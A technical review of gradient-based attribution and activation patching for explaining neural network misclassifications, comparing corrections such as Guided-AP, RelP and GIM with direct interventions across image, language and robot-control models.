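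A ReLU network can have a nonzero Hessian if it includes attention or normalisation that uses the current input's own statistics, because both are curved. The correction then accounts for these smooth parts but still misses the jumps in slope at the ReLUs. The same limit applies to sparse autoencoders with hard gates. Zhang and Wang expect the autoencoder's own ReLU to add curvature, but the Hessian would not capture any from it.

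### Patching a few units to correct the rest

A direct way to find the errors is to patch some units and compare the results with their scores. Zhang and colleagues, who include both authors of the second-order correction, introduced a method of this kind called Guided-AP in October 2026. For a single prompt, it works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution patching estimate for every unit.
2. Sort the units by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and choose a small sample with the same number from each group.
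3. Patch the sampled units and subtract each estimate from the true effect.
4. Patch the remaining units with the largest estimates until the budget runs out.
5. Add the median error of the sample to the estimate of every unit not yet patched.

The correction helps when most of the errors have the same sign and similar sizes. Suppose the sampled errors are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0. Shifting the other estimates by the median, 0.1, improves most of them, and the one large error doesn't distort them. If half the errors are 0.1 and half are −0.1, no single shift helps.

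Zhang and colleagues tested Guided-AP on neurons in Gemma-2-9B, patching 256 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer. The baseline used the same running time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates and left the other estimates uncorrected. Guided-AP's average absolute error was lower than the baseline's by 17.4% on indirect objects, 26.2% on factual completion and 19.9% on subject-verb agreement. On the larger Qwen3-32B, the reductions were 14 to 18%.

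The sample had to be representative. Using the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates instead nearly doubled the error on two of the three Gemma tasks. Both Guided-AP and simple patching found almost all of the ten most important neurons, so the improvement is mostly in the estimates for the many less important ones. This matters little to someone looking for the main causes of one misclassification.

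Guided-AP's single-prompt method doesn't use curvature, so it could also be applied to ReLU networks. However, the three first-layer errors in the worked network are 0, 0 and 1.0. Their median is 0, so the shared correction would not correct u3's error. Patching only the highest-scoring units would also miss u3, but patching a sample that includes low-scoring units might find it.

A second version corrects errors that recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues patched attention heads on a set of calibration prompts and recorded each head's average error. They then added that error to the head's average estimate on new prompts, without patching on the new prompts. On factual completion, this lowered the error of these average estimates by 75 to 79% on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

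Those figures compare corrected averages with uncorrected ones, not with averages from further patching. Where the correction helps, Zhang and colleagues project that it saves as much computation as calibration used after 500 to 2,700 prompts. On indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction increased the error by 52%. They suspect selection bias, because they had patched heads on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors there may not be typical. For an image classifier, this version would require many examples of the same kind of mistake, such as cats classified as dogs.

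### Replacing the gradient with other backward rules

Some methods change the backward pass instead of correcting its result. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which has its own backward rule for each type of layer. RelP's rules treat attention weights and the scale factor in normalisation as constants. For GELU, the coefficient is the gate value that multiplies the pre-activation, instead of the function's slope.

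In the GELU version of the worked network, v2 has a gate of 0.31 and a slope of 0.13 on the failing input. With the ordinary gradient rule for the weighted sums, RelP would give u3 a score of 0.62 instead of 0.27, closer to the true 1.0. For ReLU, the gate and the slope are both 0 when the unit is inactive, so u3 would still score 0.

RelP needs the same number of passes as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP was therefore much better at identifying which layers have larger effects, but a high correlation does not mean that the estimates have the right size.

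*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces another set of rules, called GIM, mainly to address what the paper calls attention self-repair. Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three words and reads values of 1, 1 and 0 from them. If we suppress one of the first two words, softmax moves its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. The output changes only if we suppress both.

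The gradient also disappears in this case. Let s_j be the attention weight of word j and g_j the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. The gradient with respect to the word's attention score is

s_j × Σ s_k · (g_j − g_k), summed over the other words k

If all the words with substantial weights have the same g, the differences are zero and only negligible terms remain. GIM flattens the softmax in the backward pass so that words with different values receive more weight and the gradient no longer cancels. It also treats the normalisation scale factor as a constant and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the input.

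Edin and colleagues justify the division with a small example. If two quantities are 4X and 5X, their product is 20X². At X = 3, the product is 180 and its gradient is 120. Setting X to zero lowers the product by 180, but multiplying the gradient by the change in X gives an estimate of 3 × 120 = 360. This is twice the actual change, so halving the gradient gives the exact answer.

The halving rule depends on the contrast being zero. If X is 2.9 on the contrast input, the product changes by 11.8. The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 12, and halving it gives 6. When the contrast input closely resembles the failing input, halving can therefore make a good estimate much worse.

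### Accuracy for one component or for a circuit

AtP* and GIM both raise scores that attention makes too small. AtP* corrects for saturated attention, where patching one key has a large effect that the gradient misses. GIM corrects for self-repair, where changing one attention score has almost no effect, so the gradient is right about that change. Edin and colleagues argue that changing one component at a time is the wrong standard. They compare it to a firing squad in which either of two shots would kill the prisoner. Stopping one soldier from firing would not save the prisoner, but that doesn't mean the soldier played no part.

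Zhang and Wang instead judge estimates by the effect of patching one component. By that standard, GIM was significantly worse than uncorrected attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, its error was 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for attribution patching. They accept that this doesn't invalidate GIM for finding circuits, where a group of components must work together.

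For a misclassification, the choice depends on the intended repair. If the aim is to correct the label by changing a single unit, only the effect of that unit alone matters. If either of two units can cause the error by itself, as in the earlier logic-gate case, accurate individual scores would be close to zero for both, and only patching the units together would reveal their role.

Edin and colleagues report that GIM achieved the best results on the circuit-finding part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Like the EAP-GP tests, that part measures whether the highest-scoring connections are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. On the same benchmark, more accurate individual scores often produced better circuits, but not always. Zhang and Wang's multi-step correction beat EAP and EAP-IG on two measures of circuit quality in five of six settings, although this comparison did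 not include GIM. In the sixth, Gemma-2-2B on indirect objects, EAP-IG scored 3.29 for recovered performance and the multi-step correction scored 2.15.

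## Studies that traced wrong predictions through hidden layers

In 2016, researchers were already looking inside networks for the causes of wrong predictions, but they usually used only part of the gradient-weighted difference. Some used gradients but compared the failing input with a blank one. Others compared two similar inputs but ignored the gradient, or used gradients and differences in separate steps. The image networks in these studies, such as Inception, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, are now old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. The evidence varies in strength, because only some researchers changed the suspected part of the network and checked whether the error went away.

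### Gradients without a similar input

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, an early version of their work on integrated gradients, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) examined ImageNet photographs whose true label was not among the Inception network's top five predictions. They brightened each photograph in steps, starting from black, and took the gradient of a class's probability with respect to the pixels at each step. They computed these "interior gradients" for both the label the network chose and the true label.

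The researchers reported results for two misclassified photographs. The first contained two objects, one matching the correct label and the other matching the network's prediction, and the scores for each label highlighted the matching object. The researchers suspected that the network had recognised both objects but ranked the labels wrongly. The second photograph showed a cricket that the network labelled a mantis. The scores for "cricket" and "mantis" were largely similar, and those for "mantis" highlighted the cricket, so the researchers suspected a fault in how the network recognised a mantis.

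Both suspicions concern hidden layers, but the only evidence for them is pixel scores. Hu and colleagues later tested a similar distinction, between encoder and head errors, on hidden activations. For the cricket, subtracting one set of pixel scores from the other would also have been more informative, because viewing two similar maps side by side doesn't show the small differences that decided the label.

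Sundararajan and colleagues did not rely on the gradient at the full image because it can be misleading. For a photograph of a reflex camera, that gradient mostly highlighted pixels to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out parts of these areas slightly raised the probability of "reflex camera", from 0.9938 to 0.9966. In 30 random photographs, the probability of the top class levelled off as the image brightened, usually by the time it reached about a fifth of full brightness. The logits and the hidden layers levelled off too. The gradient at the full image can therefore also mislead for hidden units when the contrast input is a black image, though a contrast input similar to the original would skip most of this brightness range.

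In the last layer, each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so the effect of setting a feature to zero can be calculated exactly. Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, retrained this layer so that each class depended on only a few features. Setting a single feature to zero then corrected over 30% of the errors.

Zeroing a feature lowers the wrong-minus-right logit by the feature's activation times the difference between its weights for the two classes. This is gradient times activation, which requires no second input. In the worked network, v1 is 1.1 on the failing input, the wrong-class score is 2.2 and the right-class score is 0.5. Zeroing v1 lowers the wrong-class score to 0 and corrects the label. Setting v1 to 0.5, its value on the contrast input (1, 1), lowers the wrong-class score only to 1.0, so the error remains.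 The wrong answer therefore depended on v1, but correcting it by zeroing v1 does not show that v1's departure from its normal value explains the error.

In *Where Do Models Go Wrong?*, Levin, Shu and colleagues (2021) looked for the filters responsible for a misclassification, rather than the activations. They computed the gradient of the loss on the misclassified image with respect to the network's weights, then combined the results for each filter. They report that removing the highest-scoring weights often improved the network's behaviour on that image.

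Weight gradients are closely related to gradient times activation, because the gradient for a weight is the sending unit's activation times the gradient with respect to the receiving unit's pre-activation. An inactive ReLU has zero activation and passes back no gradient, so all its incoming and outgoing weights have a gradient of zero. In the worked network, every weight into or out of v2 would therefore score zero, although v2 switching off accounts for 1.0 of the 2.2 rise in the wrong-class score. This method is better suited to finding filters that responded wrongly than filters that failed to respond.

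### Activation differences without gradients

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measured only the activation difference. They ran each network on ordinary images and on copies altered slightly to cause errors. They defined a channel's neuron sensitivity as the absolute difference in its activation, averaged over all positions and image pairs. The networks included VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes.

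To check whether sensitive channels also influenced the wrong label, the researchers ranked the channels of the next-to-last layer by sensitivity and, separately, by the activation on the altered image times the weight leading to the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.428, ranging from 0.36 to 0.53 across classes. A large activation difference was therefore a moderate guide to a channel's influence on the wrong-class logit.

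The study also compared the top 20 channels in each ranking and reported an average similarity of 0.554, which is harder to interpret. The printed formula divides the number of edits needed to turn one list into the other by the combined length of the lists, then subtracts the result from 1. Two lists of 20 with nothing in common need 20 substitutions, so they would score 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. The lowest reported value was 0.46, which the formula cannot produce for lists of equal length, so the calculation must have differed from the description.

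Neither comparison uses the activation difference times the weight. In the next-to-last layer, this product is exactly each channel's contribution to the change in the wrong-class score, and both factors were available. Its sign would also have shown whether a channel moved the image towards the wrong class or away from it, which sensitivity does not show.

The lack of a target class matters most in early layers. Zhang and colleagues altered images to make the network give them a particular wrong label, and repeated this for ten labels. The most sensitive channels were largely the same for every wrong label in early layers, but varied a lot in late layers. An early activation difference can therefore show that someone has altered the image, but is of little use for predicting which wrong label the network will give. The gradient of a particular wrong-class score could help to distinguish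 between the wrong labels.

Their measurements also suggest that the deviation grows gradually with depth. To compare layers, they divided each channel's total change by its total activation on the ordinary image. The table gives the averages for the most sensitive channels in the last four convolutional layers of VGG-16, under the weakest attack they tested.

| Layer | After the convolution | After the ReLU |
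|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 2.14 |
| 11 | 0.65 | 4.26 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 5.43 |
| 13 | 1.08 | 7.36 |

The ratios are much larger after the ReLUs because a ReLU can greatly reduce the activation in the denominator. The ReLUs don't amplify the error, since a ReLU can never increase the distance between two values. Suppose a channel has pre-activations of 0.1 and −1.9 at two positions, and the alteration raises the first to 1.1. The ratio before the ReLU is 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5. After the ReLU, the second position contributes nothing, so the ratio is 1.0 / 0.1 = 10, even though the change is still 1.0. Comparing convolutions only with other convolutions avoids this problem, and the ratio rises more slowly across them.

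In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues took the 10% of VGG-16's channels that were most sensitive to the image alterations and multiplied their outputs by a factor below 1. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of other channels chosen at random. At a factor of 0.95, the two versions were similarly accurate on ordinary images, but the version with weakened sensitive channels did better on altered ones. At about 0.7, weakening the sensitive channels destroyed the network's accuracy on ordinary images, while weakening the others had little effect. The network therefore also needed the sensitive channels for correct answers, so suppressing them is a poor general repair.

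### Gradients and differences in separate steps

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, used both gradients and activation differences but didn't multiply them together. They developed a viewing tool with a team that had won two 2017 competitions in fooling image classifiers. Their main subject was ResNet-101, which classified 96.3% of 1,000 ordinary photographs correctly but only 0.9% of the altered copies. The analysis had four steps:

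1. For a group of images, find a small set of feature maps in each layer that is enough to preserve the network's prediction. To estimate the effect of removing a feature map, multiply its activations by the gradient of the prediction.
2. Do this for the altered images and the originals, and compare the activations layer by layer to find where they diverge.
3. In that layer, subtract the activations on the altered images from those on the originals, and select the feature map with the largest difference.
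4. Look at the parts of images that make this feature map most active to learn what it responds to.

Liu and colleagues call the selected feature maps and their connections a datapath. The gradient in step 1 excludes feature maps that are active but irrelevant. For a photograph of a sheepdog with a ball, the most active feature map responded to the ball. When they selected by both gradient and activation, that feature map dropped out of the top five, which included feature maps that responded to dogs' ears and heads.

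The main example was an altered photograph of a panda that ResNet-101 labelled a guenon, a kind of monkey. An expert from the competition team compared 11 altered pandas, all labelled as guenons, with the 11 originals. The activations were almost identical in the early layers, diverged sharply at one layer and had almost nothing in common by the end of the network. In the layer where they diverged, the feature map with the largest difference responded to black patches that looked like a panda's ear. In the next layer, a feature map for a panda's face was also much less active on the altered images.

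In the worked network, a simplified version of this procedure finds u3, which the gradient-weighted difference at x misses. On the contrast input (1, 1), only u3 supports the right-class score, because u1 and u2 have no connection to it. The gradient for u3 is 5 × 2 = 10 and its activation is 0.2, so their product is 2.0, and step 1 selects u3 for the contrast input. It is also the only first-layer unit that is less active on the failing input, so step 3 ranks it first. The procedure finds u3 because it uses gradients from both runs, which lets a unit that becomes inactive on x still qualify through x′.

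Step 3 is weak because it ignores how much each feature map influences the score. Suppose step 1 selects two feature maps. The first falls by 3 and has a gradient of 0.1, and the second falls by 1 and has a gradient of 2. Step 3 ranks the first one higher, although it accounts for a change of only 0.3 in the score and the second accounts for 2. Multiplying each fall by its gradient would reverse the order.

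The selection in step 1 can also be arbitrary. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a follow-up to an earlier paper of the same title, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out that several feature maps may detect the same thing. In a small network, they found two almost equally good datapaths for one picture of a deer, each with a different feature map for the deer's head. Two images can therefore seem to follow different paths only because the search picked a different one of the duplicate feature maps for each.

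To reduce this problem, they made the search favour datapaths that share feature maps. They also replaced the gradient estimate with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature map, which scales that map's output. An optimiser adjusts these numbers to preserve the prediction with as few feature maps as possible. This takes a few minutes and no longer depends on a gradient at one point, but it makes the method less similar to the gradient-weighted difference.

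The follow-up compared the altered panda, the original panda and a real guenon together. The altered panda's datapath moved away from the original's over successive layers and eventually merged with the guenon's. The expert traced the missing ear back to an earlier feature map that responded to edges between black and white. It was active on the original image but not on the altered one.

The explanation for the monkey label also changed between the two papers. In 2018, the expert attributed it to a dark strip in the top right corner, with a lighter strip on each side, which resembled a guenon's face. But the original photograph contains the same strip, so the strip alone can't explain why the network misclassified only the altered copy. In 2020, the expert compared the activations on all three images and found that a feature map for animals' eyes had responded to the same corner of the altered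 copy. The alteration seemed to have created something like an eye next to the strip. Comparing activations with those on a contrast input rules out features, such as the strip, that were already in the original.

The panda may not be typical. Cao and colleagues used a strict test to count how often the datapaths diverged and merged in this way. In each of the last eight layers, the altered image's datapath had to move further from the original's, relative to its distance from that of an image of the wrong class. Across 100 classes, they compared each altered image with the five most similar images of the wrong class. On average, 0.209 of the five comparisons passed, or about 4%. The earlier method they used as a benchmark averaged 0.123, so their method detected the pattern more often, but still rarely. The higher count doesn't prove that their datapaths are more accurate, because there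 are no known correct datapaths to compare them with.

Both panda explanations rely on an expert's reading of activation maps, and that expert had helped design the tool. Neither paper reports the obvious test of copying the ear or edge feature map's activations from the original photograph into the run on the altered one to see whether the label returns to "panda".

### Wrong tokens in language models

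For most language model failures, no matched prompt that works is available, so Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, compared two possible outputs instead of two inputs. At the point where an answer went wrong, they explained the logit of the token the model wrote minus the logit of a better alternative. They multiplied each hidden activation by a modified gradient from AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for language models. Because the activations come from a single run, the method implicitly compares each one with zero.

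An answer can contain hundreds of tokens, so they first had to find the one to explain:

1. Four language models each propose the first token at which the answer departs from a correct one.
2. If at least two of them agree, people check the proposal.
3. Choose the highest-ranked alternative token that leads to a correct answer when it replaces the wrong one.
4. Keep the case only if the wrong token's logit is more than 1 higher than the alternative's.

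Most failures didn't pass. The failures came from versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable cases | Average input length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

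About 196 of the 926 failures (21%) were usable. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, Tan and colleagues found an apparent reason for most usable cases from the input-token scores alone. On those three benchmarks, the method therefore explained between a twelfth and a fifth of all the failures they had collected. On MATH, they could not explain a substantial share of the usable cases even after examining the hidden states. In one, the model was continuing a calculation of 1.0175 to the power of 20 and produced the digit 0 instead of 1. They think explaining such errors requires scores for individual neurons, but they had summed the scores within each hidden state.

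On all four benchmarks, the most common pattern was a relevant input token having too little influence. In one IFEval case, the user asked for a travel plan without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but it received no negative score. It received a clearly negative score in the larger Qwen3-4B.

To spot this pattern, someone has to know what the score should have been. In the worked network, gradient times activation on the wrong-minus-right difference gives v1 a score of 2.2 and v2 a score of 0, because v2 is inactive on the failing input. With the contrast input (1, 1), v2 has the larger score, 2.0. So when an error comes from something that failed to activate, explaining the gap between two outputs doesn't replace using a second input. In the comma example, Qwen3-4B partly substituted for a second input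 by providing the score from a model that handles the instruction better.

Hidden states added information in some cases. One prompt asked the model to repeat a request and then suggest names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model wrote "First" instead of the opening brackets, with a logit gap of 5.25. The input scores didn't explain this, because the tokens favouring the brackets also had large scores. Layer by layer, the score for the brackets rose from 6.72 to 14.0 at layer 16 and briefly overtook that of "First". Later layers added more in favour of "First". These scores show how the preference developed but don't identify a component whose repair would prevent the error.

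Tan and colleagues also ran models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on the smallest model's IFEval failures. The larger models corrected most of them, and their input scores shifted against the wrong token. Part of this shift is automatic, because the scores roughly add up to the logit gap, which had shrunk or reversed. The scores fell for the instruction, but also for the task description and the part of the answer already written. A shift confined to the instruction would have been more informative.

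This work uses two kinds of correction, and neither tests the hidden-state scores. Replacing the wrong token with the alternative leads to a correct answer, but this only confirms where in the output the error occurred. On average, masking about two of the highest-scoring input tokens was enough to move the model away from the wrong token. This supports the input scores, although the model could still answer incorrectly.

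### Copying activations between runs

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, used interventions instead of gradients. They took images that a network classified correctly, made altered copies that it misclassified, and ran both. They then copied selected channels of the first convolutional layer from the altered (failing) run into the ordinary (contrast) run. They call this form of activation patching Adversarial Intervention.

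In ResNet-20, a small network for CIFAR-10, copying one of the 16 channels lowered accuracy by up to 19 percentage points, while copying one particular set of three lowered it by 98. Three drops of 19 points would total only 57, so no ranking based on single channels could have predicted the damage from this set. Most of the 560 possible sets of three had little effect, so the damage depended on which channels were copied, not just how many.

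The other networks were harder to break. In EfficientNetV2, tested on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, copying some sets of four out of 32 channels lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. In a simple network for telling the digits 3 and 7 apart, it took almost half of the 16 channels to cause serious errors. With two other methods of altering the images, ResNet-20's accuracy collapsed only when the researchers copied nearly all the channels, though the same sets of channels still had the largest effects on the logits.

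These results show that three altered channels can be enough to cause an error when everything else is normal. They don't show that restoring those three would correct a failing run, because the other 13 altered channels together might still cause the error. Coppola and Lee also measured the effect on the logits by the length of the vector of changes. That length is never negative and combines the changes for every class, so it doesn't show whether a channel raised the wrong class's score.

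In one study, channels with larger weights tended to be more damaging. The first convolution computes weighted sums of pixels plus a bias, so subtracting the runs on the original and altered images cancels the bias and leaves only the weights applied to the alteration. Doubling a channel's weights therefore doubles its activation difference. The correlation may reflect the size of this difference more than how strongly later layers depend on the channel. Computing the gradient as well would measure that dependence separately.

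In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval worked in the other direction, repairing the 9.8 and 9.11 error by copying activations from a prompt format that worked into one that failed. A gradient-weighted difference with the gradient at x estimates this kind of effect. Sandoval measured the effect directly, without a gradient, so the study supports the choice of contrast but not the accuracy of the linear estimate.

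### Which studies corrected the error

The table lists what the researchers changed to test their explanations. The 2016 pixel study and both datapath papers displayed their explanations for the errors but did not test them this way.

| Study | Contrast | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundararajan and colleagues | black image | none | display only |
| Liu and colleagues | original photographs | none | display only |
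| Cao and colleagues | original photograph and wrong-class image | none | display only |
| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | original images | weakened sensitive channels | slightly fewer errors on altered images, then collapse |
| Wong and colleagues | zero | zeroed one feature | corrected over 30% of errors |
| Levin and colleagues | none | removed high-scoring weights | often improved the output |
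| Coppola and Lee | original images | copied altered channels into the normal run | caused errors |
| Sandoval | working prompt format | copied attention output into the failing run | corrected one of two failing number pairs |
| Tan and colleagues | alternative token | masked input tokens | moved the model away from the wrong token |

Sandoval's repair is the only one that set a hidden activation in a failing run to its value in a similar, successful run. NNrepair also corrected errors, but it did so by changing a layer's computation. Sandoval's result is also the narrowest, since it concerns one model and one kind of question.

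A correction is stronger evidence if similar changes elsewhere fail to correct the error. In the worked network, the wrong-class score is 1.7 above the right-class score, and u3 is the only first-layer unit that corrects the label when restored alone. If the gap were 0.3, restoring u1, u2 or u3 alone would correct the label, so a successful repair would be weak evidence of which unit was responsible. Coppola and Lee could rule out this ambiguity for ResNet-20 because they tried every set of three channels. For a single misclassified image, patching a random sample of other units from the same layer would provide a similar control.

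## How well the scores agree with direct intervention

Each score estimates the effect of an activation patch, so patching can check both the individual scores and the ranking they produce.

### Testing a ranking on one error

1. Choose a layer, score its units and sort them.
2. In the failing run, restore the k highest-scoring units to their values on x′. Record the label and the wrong-minus-right difference.
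3. Do the same with k random units from that layer, and repeat for many random draws.
4. Do the same with k units whose scores are near zero but whose activations clearly differ between the two inputs.
5. Repeat for several values of k.

The fourth step checks for contributions that the gradient missed at inactive ReLUs. It excludes units with equal activations on x and x′, because restoring them changes nothing. The fifth step is needed because k affects how hard the test is. In a plain chain of layers, restoring a whole layer always recovers the correct label, so any ranking passes if k is large enough.

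In the first layer of the example network, with x′ = (1, 1) and the gradient taken at x, u2 scores 0.8, u1 scores 0.4 and u3 scores 0. The wrong-minus-right difference starts at 1.7, and the label is correct once the difference falls below zero.

| Units restored | One unit | Two units |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 0.9, wrong | 0.5, wrong |
| Random, average over all draws | 0.63, correct in 1 of 3 | −0.43, correct in 2 of 3 |
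| Near-zero score | −0.3, correct | only one such unit |

Here the ranking does worse than chance, which the top row alone would not reveal.

In a large network, the top-scoring units usually outperform random units easily, because many random units barely change between the two inputs. A stricter control uses random units whose activation differences are about as large as those of the top units. If the top units do no better than these, weighting by the gradient has not improved on the activation difference alone.

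Patching random units as a control also helps detect false repairs. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that only damages the model tends to even out its outputs. In a failing run the wrong class has the highest output, so this damage lowers it and looks like a repair. The right-class logit should therefore be checked too. They prefer continuous measures for finding components, because with labels, whichever component happens to push the output across the threshold can get all the credit. Labels are better suited to confirming a finished explanation.

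We can check the scores by patching a sample of units one at a time and comparing each unit's score with the measured effect. Pearson's correlation, r, shows how closely the pairs follow a straight line, and its square, R², is the share of the variance that the line accounts for. Spearman's correlation compares only the rankings.

### Poor estimates that still found the circuit

In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching scores with the effects of direct intervention for the connections in a small language model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The agreement was weak, with an R² of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they took as a sign that attribution patching overestimated effects by about a factor of two.

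The slope doesn't show this. The slope of an ordinary least-squares line equals r times the ratio of the two standard deviations. Here the slope is about 0.5 and r is √0.27, or 0.52, so the estimates and the true effects varied by almost the same amount. The slope is well below 1 because the points are scattered, and swapping the axes would also give a slope of about 0.5.

The evidence of overestimation is stronger for a few outlying connections. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved one of these from its clean value to its corrupted value, the output changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so the initial slope overstated the total effect. The outliers all carried word embeddings, and the researchers suspect that blends of embeddings are abnormal inputs for the model.

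The same scores were nevertheless good at recovering circuits. Syed and colleagues compared them with ACDC, a slower search that patches connections and removes those with little effect. On three tasks for which earlier researchers had identified a circuit, they measured how well each method distinguished the circuit's connections from all the others. Attribution patching did best on two tasks, and a version of ACDC did best on the third.

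Both results can hold because separating two groups doesn't require accurate sizes. Suppose six connections have these effects:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R² is 0.25 and the slope is 0.5, close to the published values. The estimates rank A, B and C in reverse order, but any cut-off between 0 and 1 selects exactly these three. On the indirect-object task, only six connections outside the circuit had scores larger than 0.25 in magnitude, so the large scores mostly belonged to the circuit.

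The two comparisons also use different standards. The known circuits came from human analysis, which Syed and colleagues call imperfect, so even exact patching effects might not reproduce them. Results on the documentation task improved when ACDC ran on the connections that attribution patching had kept. For a misclassification, this supports using the scores to choose units for patching, but not to divide the error into exact shares.

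### Two robot-control models

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared the two methods on GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instruction, for example by replacing a noun with a synonym, swapping "left" and "right", or deleting the text. They then patched the attention outputs of selected layers from the run with the original instruction into the run with the altered one.

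| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

For GR00T N1.7, the estimates were almost as informative as patching. For π0.5, they were nearly useless, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

Attribution patching failed worst in π0.5 at layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, where it got the sign of the effect wrong. It predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but direct patching found strongly negative effects, at least dozens of times larger in magnitude. It also underestimated the effects at most other layers. The paper is inconsistent about where the underestimation was worst, naming the early layers in one passage and the later ones in another.

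Reversed directions can't be the whole explanation. Without them, Spearman's correlation rose to 0.251, but Pearson's was still only 0.097.

Wulff and Cangelosi suspect a threshold or saturation inside π0.5. Their choice of output, the squared error of the predicted movement, may also have contributed, because it is curved even if the network is linear. Suppose a prediction is 0.1 too high and a patch lowers it by 0.5, leaving it 0.4 too low. The squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.16, but extrapolating from the initial slope gives a fall of 0.1. Using a class logit avoids this source of error. But they used the same measure for both models, so it can't by itself explain why only one of them failed.

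The high correlation for GR00T N1.7 is also limited evidence here. It compares whole layers, using results aggregated over many sampled moments, so errors on individual inputs may have averaged out. The contrast between the two models is more useful, because it shows that good agreement in one network doesn't guarantee good agreement in another.

### A test of gradient size alone

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports another large disagreement between gradients and interventions. Ye trained small transformers, each with 16 attention heads and 4 feed-forward layers, to reverse or sort lists of numbers, and tested them on lists longer than those in training. The rank correlation between a component's gradient and the loss of accuracy from removing it averaged 0.72 for reversal but 0.27 for sorting. Across the ten sorting models, the correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64.

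Ye measured the size of the gradient with respect to each component's weights, without an activation difference or a contrast input, so the study doesn't test the gradient-weighted difference. A component with a huge gradient but the same activation on x and x′ would rank high on Ye's measure but score zero on ours. Ye also intervened differently, by replacing each component's output with its average or with zero. The study is still a reason not to treat a large gradient as evidence of importance, a mistake that multiplying by the activation difference is meant to avoid.

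The disagreement may also come partly from the interventions. In the sorting models, Ye found components with large gradients that seemed unimportant when removed one at a time. Removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8.

Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict. That ratio divides the joint loss by the average loss from removing one component, but it should divide by the sum of the individual losses. If the group had two members, the sum would be 6.2 points and the ratio about 7. With three or four members, the ratio would be about 4. The joint effect is still far larger than the individual ones suggest, so removing one component at a time would not have revealed the group's importance.

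### Objections to patching as the standard

Zhang and Wang treat patching as the causal reference, and their corrections aim to bring the estimates closer to it. One objection to this, raised earlier, is that a patched run may contain activations that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* finds that many kinds of intervention produce unnatural states. It distinguishes harmless departures, which don't alter the mechanism in question, from pernicious ones, which produce the expected output through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

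Patching u3 in the worked network produces a first layer that no input can produce, but this is harmless. The second layer then has v1 = 1.1 and v2 = 0.5, the same values as for the real input (1.4, 1), which the network classifies correctly, so the rest of the computation is the same for both.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching a direction instead of whole units can mislead. Suppose unit a is 0 on x and 1 on x′ but has no effect on the output, while unit b affects the output but is 0 on both inputs. Patching only the direction in which a and b rise equally moves the pair from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because b is now 0.5, a value it has on neither input. Restoring a and b as whole units would correctly show no effect, so the test described above avoids this particular illusion.

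Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often patches succeed through unusual activity. They first planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed off on every test prompt, so the researchers knew which successes depended on them. Their detector repeats the patched run while keeping each later neuron's activation within its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If the patch depended on activations outside that range, much of the decision disappears.

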